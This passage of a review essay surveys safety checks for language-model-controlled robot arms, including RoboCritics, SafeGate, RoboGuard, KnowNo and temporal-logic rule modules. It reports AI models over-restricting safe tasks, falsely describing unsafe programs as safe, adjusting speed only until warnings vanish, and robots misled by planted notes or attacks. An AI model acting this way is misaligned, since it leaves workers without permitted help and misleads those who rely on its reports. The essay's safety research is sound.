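The robot can still adapt to her preferences below the limit. If the integrator has approved speeds of up to 0.24 m/s for the brackets, the arm could normally move at 0.15 m/s, slow down to 0.10 m/s for a nervous worker and speed up to 0.24 m/s for one who asks it to hurry. A comparable change in GPTAlly would be to base the neutral setting on the approved limits and allow only factors between 1 and 2. This would keep most of the benefit Bastin and colleagues want, and it would also fit the Machinery Regulation's restriction on operators changing safety settings.

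### How far to trust the model's choices

A wrong number from a model can look as reasonable as a right one. The cautious-looking descent into the bin and the 0.49 m distance are both examples. An engineer might catch either mistake, but the worker these systems are meant for couldn't.

The answer may also change from one run to the next, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Bastin and colleagues acknowledge this and use fixed software to check the positions GPT-4 suggests. In live demonstrations by Sermanet and colleagues, a model with a constitution approved cutting a banana once and objected another time, giving the banana's fragility as the reason. The camera images weren't identical, but few people would have treated the two cases differently. None of these studies measures how much a model's chosen speed varies between runs. Any variation would matter,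 because a contact measurement made with one program doesn't cover a faster program that the model writes the next day.

These models also have nothing like the reliability ratings of safety functions. PL d means less than one dangerous failure in a century of continuous operation. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of those mistakes might be harmless, but the gap is enormous. Adding a second copy of the model wouldn't close it the way a second processor protects against a hardware fault, because both copies are likely to share the same misunderstanding.

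Too much caution is also a safety problem, because a worker whose robot keeps objecting to harmless requests will stop reading the objections or find a way around them. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall results in the tests by Cui and colleagues but restricted almost half of the safe tasks in single images. In the tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro caught nearly every unsafe action but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones.

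Supporters of leaving limits to the model can cite some evidence that models are improving quickly, but the progress is uneven. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the pass rate on single images rose from 40.8% to 51.5%, and unnecessary restrictions fell from 75.4% to 47.0%. GPT-6 Astra, however, did better than GPT-5.5 on single images but worse on sequences, so an employer can't assume that an upgrade will make the robot safer.

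Fixed limits also miss hazards, and they miss the same ones every time. A safety controller configured for foam applies the foam speed limit to every sharp bracket. A model that detects most sharp edges is better than a controller that detects none, as long as the model can only make the limits stricter. Its warning that a bracket is sharp also deserves more trust than the speed it sets, because the tests provide evidence that the warnings are reliable but almost none that the speeds are.

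## Separate checks on the command and the generated program

Robot suppliers can also fill in missing limits by having experts write safety rules once, then using software to apply them to every task a lay user requests. An external checker can draw on more knowledge than the safety controller, and it tests the language model's output instead of relying on the model to follow a prompt. Two systems from 2026 apply checks at different stages. SafeGate screens the worker's command before any program exists, and *RoboCritics* describes checks on the motion that a generated program would cause.

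### Five checks on the arm's motion

RoboCritics, built at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, checks programs generated for the UR3e, a small Universal Robots arm. It runs each program in simulation and records the position of every part of the arm at each moment. It then applies five checks, called critics, to this record. The critics closely match the checks in CoFrame, the training software for novices. Each returns "OK", a warning or an error, with an explanation.

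| Check | Warning | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Space usage | The arm sweeps through more than half of its allowed workspace | The arm leaves the workspace |
| Collision | The gripper comes within a set distance of an object | The gripper hits the object |
| Joint speed | Part of the arm moves faster than the recommended 1 m/s | Part of the arm exceeds the robot's maximum speed |
| Gripper direction | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point | The same, but faster or more directly |
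| Pinch points | Two parts of the arm come close enough together to endanger a hand | The parts come closer still |

Despite its name, the joint-speed check measures how fast a point on each part of the arm travels through space. It compares two successive records:

v = ‖p_t − p_(t−1)‖ / Δt

Here, p_t is the point's position in one record, p_(t−1) is its position in the previous record, and Δt is the time between the two records. Suppose the simulation records the arm every 0.05 seconds. If the gripper moves 1 cm between two records, its speed is 0.2 m/s, which is fine. If the elbow moves 6 cm in that time, its speed is 1.2 m/s, and the check issues a warning. Checking the motion has an advantage over checking the code, because someone reading the program would see only the gripper's 0.2 m/s.

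The invented bracket program would still pass this check, because its handover speed in line 7 is exactly 1.0 m/s and the warning applies only above that. The contact limits require a much lower speed. None of the five checks covers what the gripper is holding or how hard it grips, so the speed check would also miss the swinging end of a long rail.

An expert can change a threshold or add a check without modifying the language model, so an integrator could lower the 1 m/s threshold to a figure from the risk assessment. It would be harder to make the checks account for the worker, because the simulation gets its objects from a file written beforehand.

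When a check finds a problem, the user can press a "Fix" button. The software then sends the warning and a suggested remedy to the language model, which revises the program. For excessive speed, the message suggests slowing the movement commands and mentions that the job may take longer. The researchers noticed that the model (GPT-4o, since superseded) kept adjusting the speed setting until the warning disappeared and didn't try a different way of moving. That works when the arm is too fast, but it won't help when the route is dangerous.

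### The same rules in the prompt

Before testing the system on people, the researchers compared it with a simpler alternative, which was to describe the rules in the prompt and tell the model to revise any program that might break them. The model had up to five attempts to write a program for each of three simulated jobs: recycling, sorting apples and preparing breakfast. Scores ran from 0 to 10, and each of the five checks added two points for no issue, one for a warning and none for an error.

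Programs averaged 6.3 with the rules in the prompt and 7.7 with the separate checks, though both approaches scored 8 on the sorting job. With the rules in its prompt, the model often described unsafe programs as safe. It once wrote that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety". Models that wrote such explanations often still failed to produce safe motions, and a model given only its own code can't measure the resulting movement.

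The comparison is biased towards the separate checks in two ways. The score comes from the same five checks, so a program revised to satisfy them will score well. The model also used all five attempts when it received feedback from the checks, but with only the prompt it judged the program finished after an average of 2.3. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra rounds of revision.

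Neither version reliably removed pinch points, where the arm's parts could trap a hand. The researchers blame the limited number of attempts, the arm's starting position and the small action library. A checker can detect a danger that the model can't avoid with the commands available to it, and the only safe response then is not to run the program.

### What people did with the warnings

Eighteen people aged 19 to 68 then programmed the same three jobs, with ten minutes per job. Half had the checks, and the other half used the same software without them.

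| Job | Average score with checks | Average score without checks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No |

The checks didn't make the software noticeably harder to use. But a gain of 1.2 points amounts to little more than one fewer warning, and a score of 6.7 means that a typical program still had a warning or an error from at least two of the five checks. The total also doesn't show how serious each problem is. A program whose only fault is driving the gripper into an object scores 8, while one with three mild warnings scores 7. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the checks' results with robotics experts' judgments, so the study can't establish that a higher-scoring program is safer.

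The participants cared most about collisions. One paid no attention to speed ("I didn't got bothered by joint speed") because they assumed the robot would be behind a barrier, which the worker's bench does not have. Although an expert had written the speed rule, participants could switch each check on or off, so a lay user decided whether the rule mattered.

Participants had mixed opinions of the one-click fixes. One said, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in," and pressed the buttons again if something still didn't work. Another found a fix too cautious because the robot got stuck avoiding an object it could have passed over. Several preferred to type their own corrections, and one put off the checks until the program already worked. A participant with little programming experience said the fixes had given them an idea of which numbers to change.

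A sensible system would let users ignore a warning about wasted space but not one about speed near a person. Otherwise, the person who pressed the buttons without reading was using the system much as a busy worker would. Working this way is safe only if the checks cover the hazards of the job, since no person is looking for them.

### Screening the command

Checking the robot's motion can't reveal that the worker has asked for something she shouldn't have. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) describe SafeGate, which decides whether a command should reach the robot's planning software. Its ideas about hazards come from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard on machine safety.

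A language model does the first part of the work. It receives the command, a description of the scene, whatever is known about the person and a statement of what the robot can do. It looks for hazards in the task itself, then in the surroundings, then in the person's circumstances. At each level it considers four kinds of hazard:

- Physical hazards, such as the edge of a bracket
- Psychological hazards, such as frightening someone or invading their privacy
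- Operational hazards, where the task is beyond what the robot can safely do
- Consequential hazards, which remain after the task, such as a bracket left on the floor

For each hazard, the model records how severe it is, whether anything can prevent it and how confident the model is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision. The prompt requires the model to flag anything unknown about the person rather than assume the unknown is harmless. The model can check each of the twelve combinations of level and hazard for omissions.

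SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template written by a person. A template names a class of hazard and contains the conditions that prevent it, with blanks for the objects in the command. Ordinary code makes the decision by applying the first rule below that fits.

| What the analysis found | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone | Reject |
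| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Defer and ask a question |
| A hazard without a template | Defer until someone adds a template |
| A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask a question |
| A critical hazard that the model isn't sure about | Defer and ask a question |
| None of these | Authorize |

The same findings always lead to the same decision, and anyone can look up which rule applied. But the findings come from a language model, and if they vary from one run to the next, so will the decision.

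### A contract for the task

If SafeGate authorizes a command, it combines the matching templates into a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. These examples for the worker's request are invented.

| Kind of condition | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Throughout the task | The bracket's sharp edge points away from anyone within reach |
| Guard | Before a particular action | The worker has hold of the bracket before the gripper opens |
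| Abort condition | Whenever it becomes true | Someone's hand is in the bin |

The planning software receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. A checker then steps through the plan without moving the robot. It tracks facts such as what the robot is holding, which objects are hot or sharp and how far away people are, and tests every condition against them. If the plan still breaks the contract after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the task. While the robot works, the software tests the guards before each action, the invariants after it and the abort conditions at both points. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't restart it.

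This contract covers dangers that the motion checks miss. For example, a guard on opening the gripper would prevent the timed release in the bracket program. But Obi and colleagues don't list speed or force among the facts that the plan checker tracks, so the checker would allow a handover at 1.0 m/s. A bench like hers would need both kinds of check.

The software also tests the contract's conditions only before and after the handover in line 7, a single action that lasts about a second. If she reaches into the arm's path during the handover, a scanner or the safety controller has to stop the arm.

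### The test on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the screening stages on 230 written commands for fetching, moving and assisting. Experts had labelled 83 safe and 100 unsafe, and nearly all the others were ambiguous, meaning that the robot should ask for more information. The researchers compared SafeGate with two language models on their own and with two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, neither of which can defer. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

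| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Can't defer | Can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Can't defer | Can't defer |

The plain models blocked unsafe commands as well as SafeGate did, but they held up so many safe ones that a worker would soon stop using them. SafeGate's structured analysis evidently helped GPT-4o recognise ordinary requests. Accepting none of 100 unsafe commands is a strong result, although it is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%.

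SafeGate is weakest on ambiguous commands. It deferred on only 28.3% of them and authorized or rejected the rest without asking. Obi and colleagues suggest that it resolved some of these commands through its own reasoning, but in their benchmark the correct response is to ask a question. GPT-4o on its own asked far more often. The bracket request is also ambiguous, so SafeGate's results on safe and unsafe commands are a poor guide to how it would handle that request.

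The researchers wrote the first templates, for homes, and supplied the benchmark. Their templates may therefore suit the test commands better than they would suit factory requests. A workplace that adopted SafeGate would have to write its own templates.

The comparison also puts the two older systems at a disadvantage, because their designers built them for other purposes. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as compliance with the command. Its software translates the user's words into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never" and "not until", then prevents the language model from choosing any step that would break the formula. SELP can enforce "never go left of the bin" if the worker says it, but it can't enforce a limit she leaves out, so a dangerous command that contains no restriction gets through.

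Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues introduced RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). They gave a wheeled robot three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model, which never receives the user's request, applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes constraints such as "never go to region 1". An algorithm then checks the robot's plan against these constraints. They mainly wanted to stop people from deliberately tricking the robot into doing harm. RoboGuard cut the success rate of one strong method of attack from 92.3% to 2.3%.

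Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan will always satisfy the constraints. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the constraints are the right ones. The failures they observed happened when the model left out constraints, sometimes because the danger was subtle. For example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning step by step before writing its constraints, the attackers' success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

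SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard authorized 28 of them. SELP authorized all ten tasks that were dangerous because information was missing. But the 30 tasks included no safe ones, so a system that refused everything would also have scored perfectly. And because SafeGate blocked them all, these simulations never used a safety contract. The only evidence for the contracts comes from trials on a real robot, for which Obi and colleagues give no figures.

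### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o is old, and the case for separate checks would be weaker if current models no longer needed them. Newer results on this differ between tasks where the model only makes a decision and tasks where it controls a robot.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step, on written commands for a household robot, a delivery robot and a production cell with a collaborative arm. When the models wrote plans with no checker, the plans from all six versions carried out only 3 of 852 unsafe instructions. Adding a checker for numerical limits and undefined commands left the number at 3, since few of the remaining mistakes involved a number over its limit.

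Derner also tried a check modelled partly on SafeGate, which used three yes/no questions to test whether a command was unsafe, impossible or ambiguous. The check did better than an unchecked plan on household commands and slightly worse in the other two settings, and it let through five unsafe instructions. It had none of SafeGate's templates or contracts, so its results are at best a rough indication of how SafeGate would perform with these models.

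CATWAY itself replaces fixed rules with costs. An operator decides how bad each mistake would be. In the main test, carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20 points, asking about an unsafe one costs 2 and asking about a clear one costs 1. Suppose a command is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected costs are then:

- carry it out: 20(1 − p)
- ask first: p + 2(1 − p)

Carrying out the command is the better choice only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. The software estimates p by asking the model the question ten times and combining the answers with separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. It carried out none of the unsafe instructions, but it went ahead with only 72% of the clear household commands, compared with 92% when the model made the choice directly. In the production cell alone, the improvement over simpler methods was not statistically significant.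 Still, an employer may find it easier to say how much worse an injury is than a delay, as this method requires, than to list every hazard.

Models that control a robot do much worse. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let six leading models operate robot arms in 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Without extra safeguards, the models caused harm or came close to it in 9% to 77% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The tasks were deliberately difficult. Some included a written note meant to mislead the robot, and in one a cat jumped into the basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. The rates don't predict how often harm or near-harm would occur in ordinary use, but they are far higher than the 3 in 852 that Derner found on paper.

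A model may also behave differently depending on its role. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) compares a model that is already controlling a robot arm with the same model answering a separate safety question before the arm moves. The model is more likely to refuse when answering the safety question. The prompt for controlling the arm included an instruction to work towards the user's goal and a note that other software would limit movements that were too fast or out of bounds. That note may have led the model to rely on the other software for safety.

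Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy in which both the controlling model and three checks receive a safety policy written in ordinary language. The checks use camera images to review the task, each action, and operations that are hard to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At the worker's bench, the third check would review line 9 just before the bracket drops. A second model rates the safety of each step from 0 to 1, and the step goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none in the physical tasks.

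SafeGate applies its rules with fixed code, whereas the effect of this policy depends on the second model's judgement. Each check with GPT-6 Luna also took about 20 seconds, and a task needed at least ten checks, which would add more than three minutes to a handover. Zhu and colleagues avoided this delay by using faster models that return only a score.

### Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for

The main objection to expert rules is that they cover only what the experts foresaw. Obi and colleagues make this point themselves about earlier systems, which they call "structurally blind to everything else". *ARGOS* (2026) explains why language models make the problem worse. Safety engineers traditionally list a machine's functions and look for the hazards of each, but a robot that takes open-ended instructions has no fixed list of functions. An integrator can study the hazards of lifting and moving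 a bracket, but is unlikely to foresee a worker asking the arm to prop a fire door open with one.

When SafeGate finds a hazard that has no template, it stops and asks the user to add one. This is better than guessing, and SafeGate did make such requests in the trials on a real robot. However, the approach has two weaknesses.

SafeGate can request a template only if the language model has identified the hazard. If the model misses the bracket's edge, SafeGate finds no missing template and authorizes the task. The template library therefore guards against dangers that the model identifies but nobody has dealt with, but not against those that both the model and the experts missed.

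The request may also go to the wrong person. The worker can tell the software that the brackets are sharp, but a template needs formal conditions for preventing the injury, including any distances. Asking her to write them returns the job to the person who left the limits out. A supervisor or an integrator could write them instead, but the robot would have to wait until they had. That delay is worth accepting, because otherwise the worker would be writing a safety rule while in a hurry to get her brackets.

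Some researchers want software to take over part of the work of writing the rules. In *AIR* (2026), 20 rules were enough for 250 tasks with robots and similar agents, because one rule usually works for a group of similar risks, though a different kind of risk generally needed a new rule. GPT-5 could write usable rules from examples, but some were too specific to the example and others too vague, so people still had to correct them. *AutoSpec* (2026), which deals mainly with software agents, points out that rules also go out of date as they start to raise false alarms or miss new hazards, and that experts have too little time to update them. Its system revises the rules automatically, using records of past runs that people have marked as safe or unsafe.

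Experts can cover more hazards with a short list of rules by basing them on the properties of objects. *ARGOS* reasons from these properties instead of looking up hazards by name. A rule about anything sharp covers brackets, blades and broken glass, as well as sharp parts introduced later. The software then has to recognise that a part is sharp, which is a narrower problem than foreseeing every task. Larger collections also require choosing the constraints that apply to the current task, which *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) identifies as a key challenge.

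A correct rule can also fail because the software lacks a fact needed to apply it. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when the light curtain is clear but unsafe when someone is standing in it. They tested four small models on 15 commands, each in one safe and one unsafe situation. Without readings from the machine, no model could reliably tell the two situations apart, even when it had the rules. With the readings, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules to the same readings got all 15 right, which was expected because the same rules defined the right answers.

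A checker therefore needs the position of the worker's hand when the gripper descends, not just when she spoke. This is also a reason to use ordinary code wherever there is a rule and a reliable measurement, and to keep the language model for questions that have neither.

SafeGate rejects a whole request if any part of it is unsafe, and leaves repairing such commands to future work. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system that drops only the unsafe part and completes the rest. With this system, if the worker asked for the brackets and for one of them to be used to hold the fire door open, she would still get the brackets.

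How much the objection matters depends on how open-ended the robot's job is. At a bench where the integrator has approved a range of tasks, experts can go through most of the hazards in advance, and the software can reject anything outside that range. A home robot has no such range, since its owner may ask it to do anything in the house. Its rules will always have gaps, and it will depend much more on a language model to detect them.

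## Asking the user to supply the limits

The worker at the bench knows things that no expert could have written down in advance. She can feel that today's brackets are rougher than last month's, and she knows a colleague comes past at ten to collect finished parts. She is also the person most likely to get hurt, so she has a strong reason to want the limits right. In a home, the owner may be the only person who can notice that a toddler has learned to reach the worktop.

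She left these facts out of her request, but she might well supply them if the software prompted her with a question, let her set standing rules in her own words, or showed her the program before running it.

### When a robot should ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a rule for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then discards every option for which the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, is below a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option, or asks the person to choose if there are several.

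The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping enough options that the correct one is among them at a chosen rate. Someone first collects N example situations and marks the correct option in each. The software sorts the model's confidence in those correct options from highest to lowest. For a permitted failure rate ε, the threshold is the value in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

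where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine examples, and the model's confidence in the correct options was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. If the robot may fail 20% of the time, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.35.

Suppose there are two bins on the worker's bench. If the model's confidence is 0.50 for the left bin and 0.40 for the right, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one she meant. If the values are 0.75 and 0.15, only the left bin is above it, and the robot goes ahead without asking. If the robot may fail only 10% of the time, k rises to 9 and the threshold drops to 0.10, so the robot asks more often, including in both of these cases.

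Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot settled on the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked the user. It asked in 67% of trials, but the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in ordinary use might ask less often.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples and the person always answers correctly. If people chose wrongly one time in ten, the 87% would fall to about 80%.

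A more serious problem for safety is that KnowNo looks for disagreement between plans. In one kitchen task, the robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot should ask which bowl, and the answer also prevents a fire. If the metal bowl had been the only one, the model might have found a single plausible plan and carried it out. Similarly, if every plan for the brackets moves the arm at 1.0 m/s, the robot may ask about the bin but has no reason to ask about the speed.

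### Better questions

Later work has changed what happens around this rule more than the rule itself. Derner points out that KnowNo and its close relatives choose only between acting and asking, and his own system adds refusing as a separate choice with its own penalty. He also tested a version of KnowNo's rule that counts a model's repeated answers instead of reading its confidence. On household commands, this version received a higher penalty for mistakes and unnecessary questions than his system did (0.40 points per command against 0.28). In two new settings, including the production cell, the two scored about the same.

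Models that have no such rule seldom ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often models asked for clarification when a partner told them to place a piece, though not every turn called for a question. GPT-5 asked in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text. The newer GPT-5.5 asked less often, in 6.2% and 8.8%.

The wording of the question matters too, because a person may not be able to answer it. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), the robot asks about whichever visible feature best separates the candidates. With four bins, two red and two blue, asking about the colour halves the possibilities, while asking for the part number identifies the bin. If two features separate the bins equally well, the robot asks about the one people remember more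 easily, according to a survey of 1,200 people. In an online test based on 120 photographed scenes, one question was enough to identify the right object 88.5% of the time.

This method uses ease of answering only to break ties, so the robot would still ask the worker for a part number she may not know. For safety questions, ease of answering should probably come first, since a wrong answer can do more harm than a second question.

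The request for brackets needs questions of another kind:

| Question | Can she answer it? | What the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Do these brackets have sharp edges? | Yes, by looking | Which way the bracket faces, and whether the arm may hand it over at all |
| In your hand, or on the tray? | Yes | Whether the arm has to come within her reach |
| One at a time, when you're ready? | Yes | Whether the program waits between brackets |
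| Will you reach into the bin while the arm is working? | Yes, but she may forget | How slowly the gripper descends |
| Could anyone else come near the arm? | Only in part | Whether a scanner has to be running |
| How hard may the gripper squeeze? | No | Nothing, because an expert should set it |

The first, fourth and fifth questions are about things the user left out, so a robot would ask them only if it had a checklist or, like SafeGate, had spotted the hazard itself. The prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) tells the model to write one polite question that presents the available options. That works for choosing between two bins, but not for these three questions.

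Users would also find six questions before every delivery intolerable. The software could ask about the edges once for each new type of part and store the answer, but it would have to ask about the other people each time or rely on a scanner to detect them.

### Rules in the user's own words

A user can also state a rule once and have software enforce it from then on. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a module for this that attaches to an existing robot planner. It translates each rule into linear temporal logic, the kind of notation that SELP uses for commands. "Never pick up phone" becomes

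```
G ! is_grabbed(phone)
```

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not".

A language model translates each rule into a formula by picking out the things the rule mentions and matching them to a fixed vocabulary. An expert then checks the formula. Software combines all the formulas into an automaton, which defines which situations may follow which. Before each action, the module works out what the action would change. If the automaton doesn't allow the resulting situation, the module blocks the action and reports the rule it would have broken to the planning model, so that the model can try something else.

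Suppose the worker says, "Don't let go of the bracket before I have hold of it." Using an invented vocabulary, the translation might be

```
(! releases_bracket) W worker_holds
```

where W means that the first part must stay true until the second becomes true, if it ever does. The bracket program gets as far as line 9 and tries to open the gripper after its one-second wait. She isn't holding the bracket yet, so the module blocks the command and explains why. The model now needs a way to wait for her grip. None of the five commands in the library can detect it, so unless somebody adds a sensor and a sixth command, the arm can only hold on to the bracket.

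This formula also has a flaw that she is unlikely to notice. Once she has taken the first bracket, "until" is satisfied for good, and the gripper may drop all the others. The rule she meant is

```
G (releases_bracket → worker_holds)
```

so that every time the gripper lets go, she must be holding the bracket. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, makes the general point that a formally valid plan can still miss the safety meaning the user intended. Both formulas are reasonable translations of her English sentence, which is why someone has to check them.

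The experiments support the method when an expert checks. Yang, Raman and colleagues gave simulated robots household tasks with one to five rules each, and gave a real four-legged robot tasks with up to ten. The planning model was GPT-4. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot broke no rule.

| Method | Simulated, moving between rooms | Simulated, handling objects | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
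| Rules written in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| Safety chip, translation unchecked | 84% | 94% | Not tested |
| Safety chip, translation checked by an expert | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The checked version also completed 98% of the tasks, so the rules rarely kept it from finishing. On the real robot with more than five rules, the model that had the rules only in its prompt broke at least one every time. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, but the gap between the checked and prompt-only versions was very large.

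Experts in temporal logic composed the rules in English and checked the formulas, so these results don't show that a lay user could write the rules. The simulator also supplied perfect information about where everything was, whereas a real bench needs a sensor for every fact in a rule. Some of the formulas are hard to read, even for a patient reader. For example, "You can visit hallway at most three times" becomes a nested expression several lines long.

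The vocabulary covered places, objects and their states, such as whether something was open or switched on. It had no terms for speed or force, so "never move fast near my hand" could not have been translated. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, can express measured quantities. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses a model to translate instructions into this notation but still relies on people who know formal methods to verify the results.

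### Attempts to do without the expert

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines temporal logic with KnowNo's way of deciding when to ask. A model builds the formula one symbol at a time, treating each symbol as a question with several possible answers. If more than one answer passes the threshold, a second model answers the same question, and the software keeps only the answers both models gave. The user chooses only if several are left. In one experiment, this cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

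That is a big reduction, but the remaining questions are the hardest, and they concern pieces of a logical formula. Someone who has never heard of temporal logic can't sensibly choose between the symbols for "until" and "always." The software would have to present the choice as a concrete situation, with a question such as "After you've taken the first bracket, may the gripper drop the second?" The method's guarantee also covers only whether the formula matches the instruction, so, like RoboGuard's proof, it can't reveal a missing rule.

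A workplace could instead take its rules from documents it already has. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a model to convert laboratory manuals and chemical safety statements into checks that run before each robot action. On sources the model hadn't seen, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with the untrained translator to 23.8% with the full system, and only 23% of the translated conditions matched the human version exactly. Translation without an expert has improved, but it is still far too unreliable for a rule that protects someone's hand.

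*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) objects that temporal logic, like other written rules, covers only the dangers that somebody has listed. A worker asked to write the list would have to include just as many dangers.

### Showing the program back

People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to state a rule, so some systems display the program and let the user correct it. *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) turns generated code into a flowchart. The user can rearrange the boxes, edit their descriptions, or select some and ask the model about them. The system then updates the code to match.

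Sixteen people with little programming experience used it to program a wheeled service robot that could travel, talk and detect people. All of them completed the three tasks, ten within the time allowed. The average usability score was 72.3 out of 100, which is good, and twelve people found the flowchart intuitive. Three found it hard without basic programming knowledge. One complained about updates, saying, "I'm not sure where it made changes." Unclear updates matter for safety because a correction to one step might alter another that the user had already approved.

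The boxes describe behaviour in ordinary words instead of showing the program's parameters. This makes them readable, but under a box labelled "hand over the bracket", the robot could move at any speed. The study included no physical limits, and it didn't measure how many errors people found.

PRAISE applies a similar idea to pharmacies that prepare medicines for individual patients. Gargioni's *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* describes how a pharmacist tells a chat assistant what to mix, how to fill the capsules and where to store them. The assistant summarises the preparation, and the pharmacist then checks it again on a screen with one block for each stage. Nine people in the field, six of them pharmacists, tried it. They valued having both the chat and the screen, and one liked the screen because it was easier to relate to her real work.

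Three participants gave their mixing action the same name as the stage it belonged to, "Mixing". When the assistant's confirmation looked odd, they checked the side panel and worked out what had happened. This is modest evidence that a display in familiar terms helps people investigate something strange. But nobody planted errors to test whether participants would catch them, and the robot's part was only simulated.

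PRAISE lets users set a speed for stirring, but not for moving near people. Gargioni assumes that robotics experts calibrate the arm, that objects stay in fixed positions, and that a collaborative robot avoids dangerous collisions by itself. The last assumption is too strong, because no arm is safe with every tool and part.

His later system, ADMIRABLE, adds a simulated robot so users can watch the task before the real arm moves. Eleven of the twelve lay participants completed all five tasks. The task that required building an "if" condition out of blocks accounted for 22 of the 47 repeated attempts. Many safety rules have this form, such as "if she isn't holding it, don't let go".

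Most participants found the simulation useful for checking, and some said it helped them notice errors. However, the user decides beforehand whether a sensor condition will be true in the simulation. If the worker simulates only the case in which she has taken the bracket, she won't see it fall. *SHRIMP* (2026) also combines a list of basic steps with a simulation. People in its user study felt more in control and found the system more transparent, but feeling in control isn't a measure of how many unsafe programs they stopped.

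### Drawing a keep-out zone

Drawing may work better than words for setting limits on where the arm is allowed to go. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners already mark forbidden areas on a map in an app. The worker could similarly trace a box around her seat on a tablet, or view the box over the real bench through an augmented-reality headset. There would be no sentence to mistranslate, and she could see at once whether the box covered her seat.

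Both the arm and the user move in three dimensions, so a zone drawn around her while she sits upright won't cover her face when she leans forward. The planning software must also keep the whole arm and anything it carries out of the zone, including the end of a long rail. Because lay users shouldn't have the password to the safety configuration, her zone would normally be a request to the planning software, with the integrator's safety planes still in force. Her zone should be able to add protected space around her but never remove any.

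### Whether people really check

All these methods depend on a person paying attention, and the limited evidence on whether people do is not encouraging. Two of Gargioni's twelve participants accepted the chat's suggestions without fully checking them, and he quotes them as saying, "I trust it, the system knows more than me." One user of RoboCritics pressed the "Fix" button without taking in the warning. These were short sessions with a researcher watching, and people who repeat the same approval many times a day are unlikely to be more careful.

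Time pressure makes it worse, because the worker wants the brackets quickly, every question delays them, and "yes" is usually the fastest answer. A user who insists may also get the robot to carry out an unsafe command, which is why Derner set a higher penalty for asking about an unsafe command than about a clear one. He also tested a scripted user who replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." This reply never got an unsafe command past his full system, but it once got one past a cheaper version. He notes that real people may give partial or wrong answers, or insist in different words.

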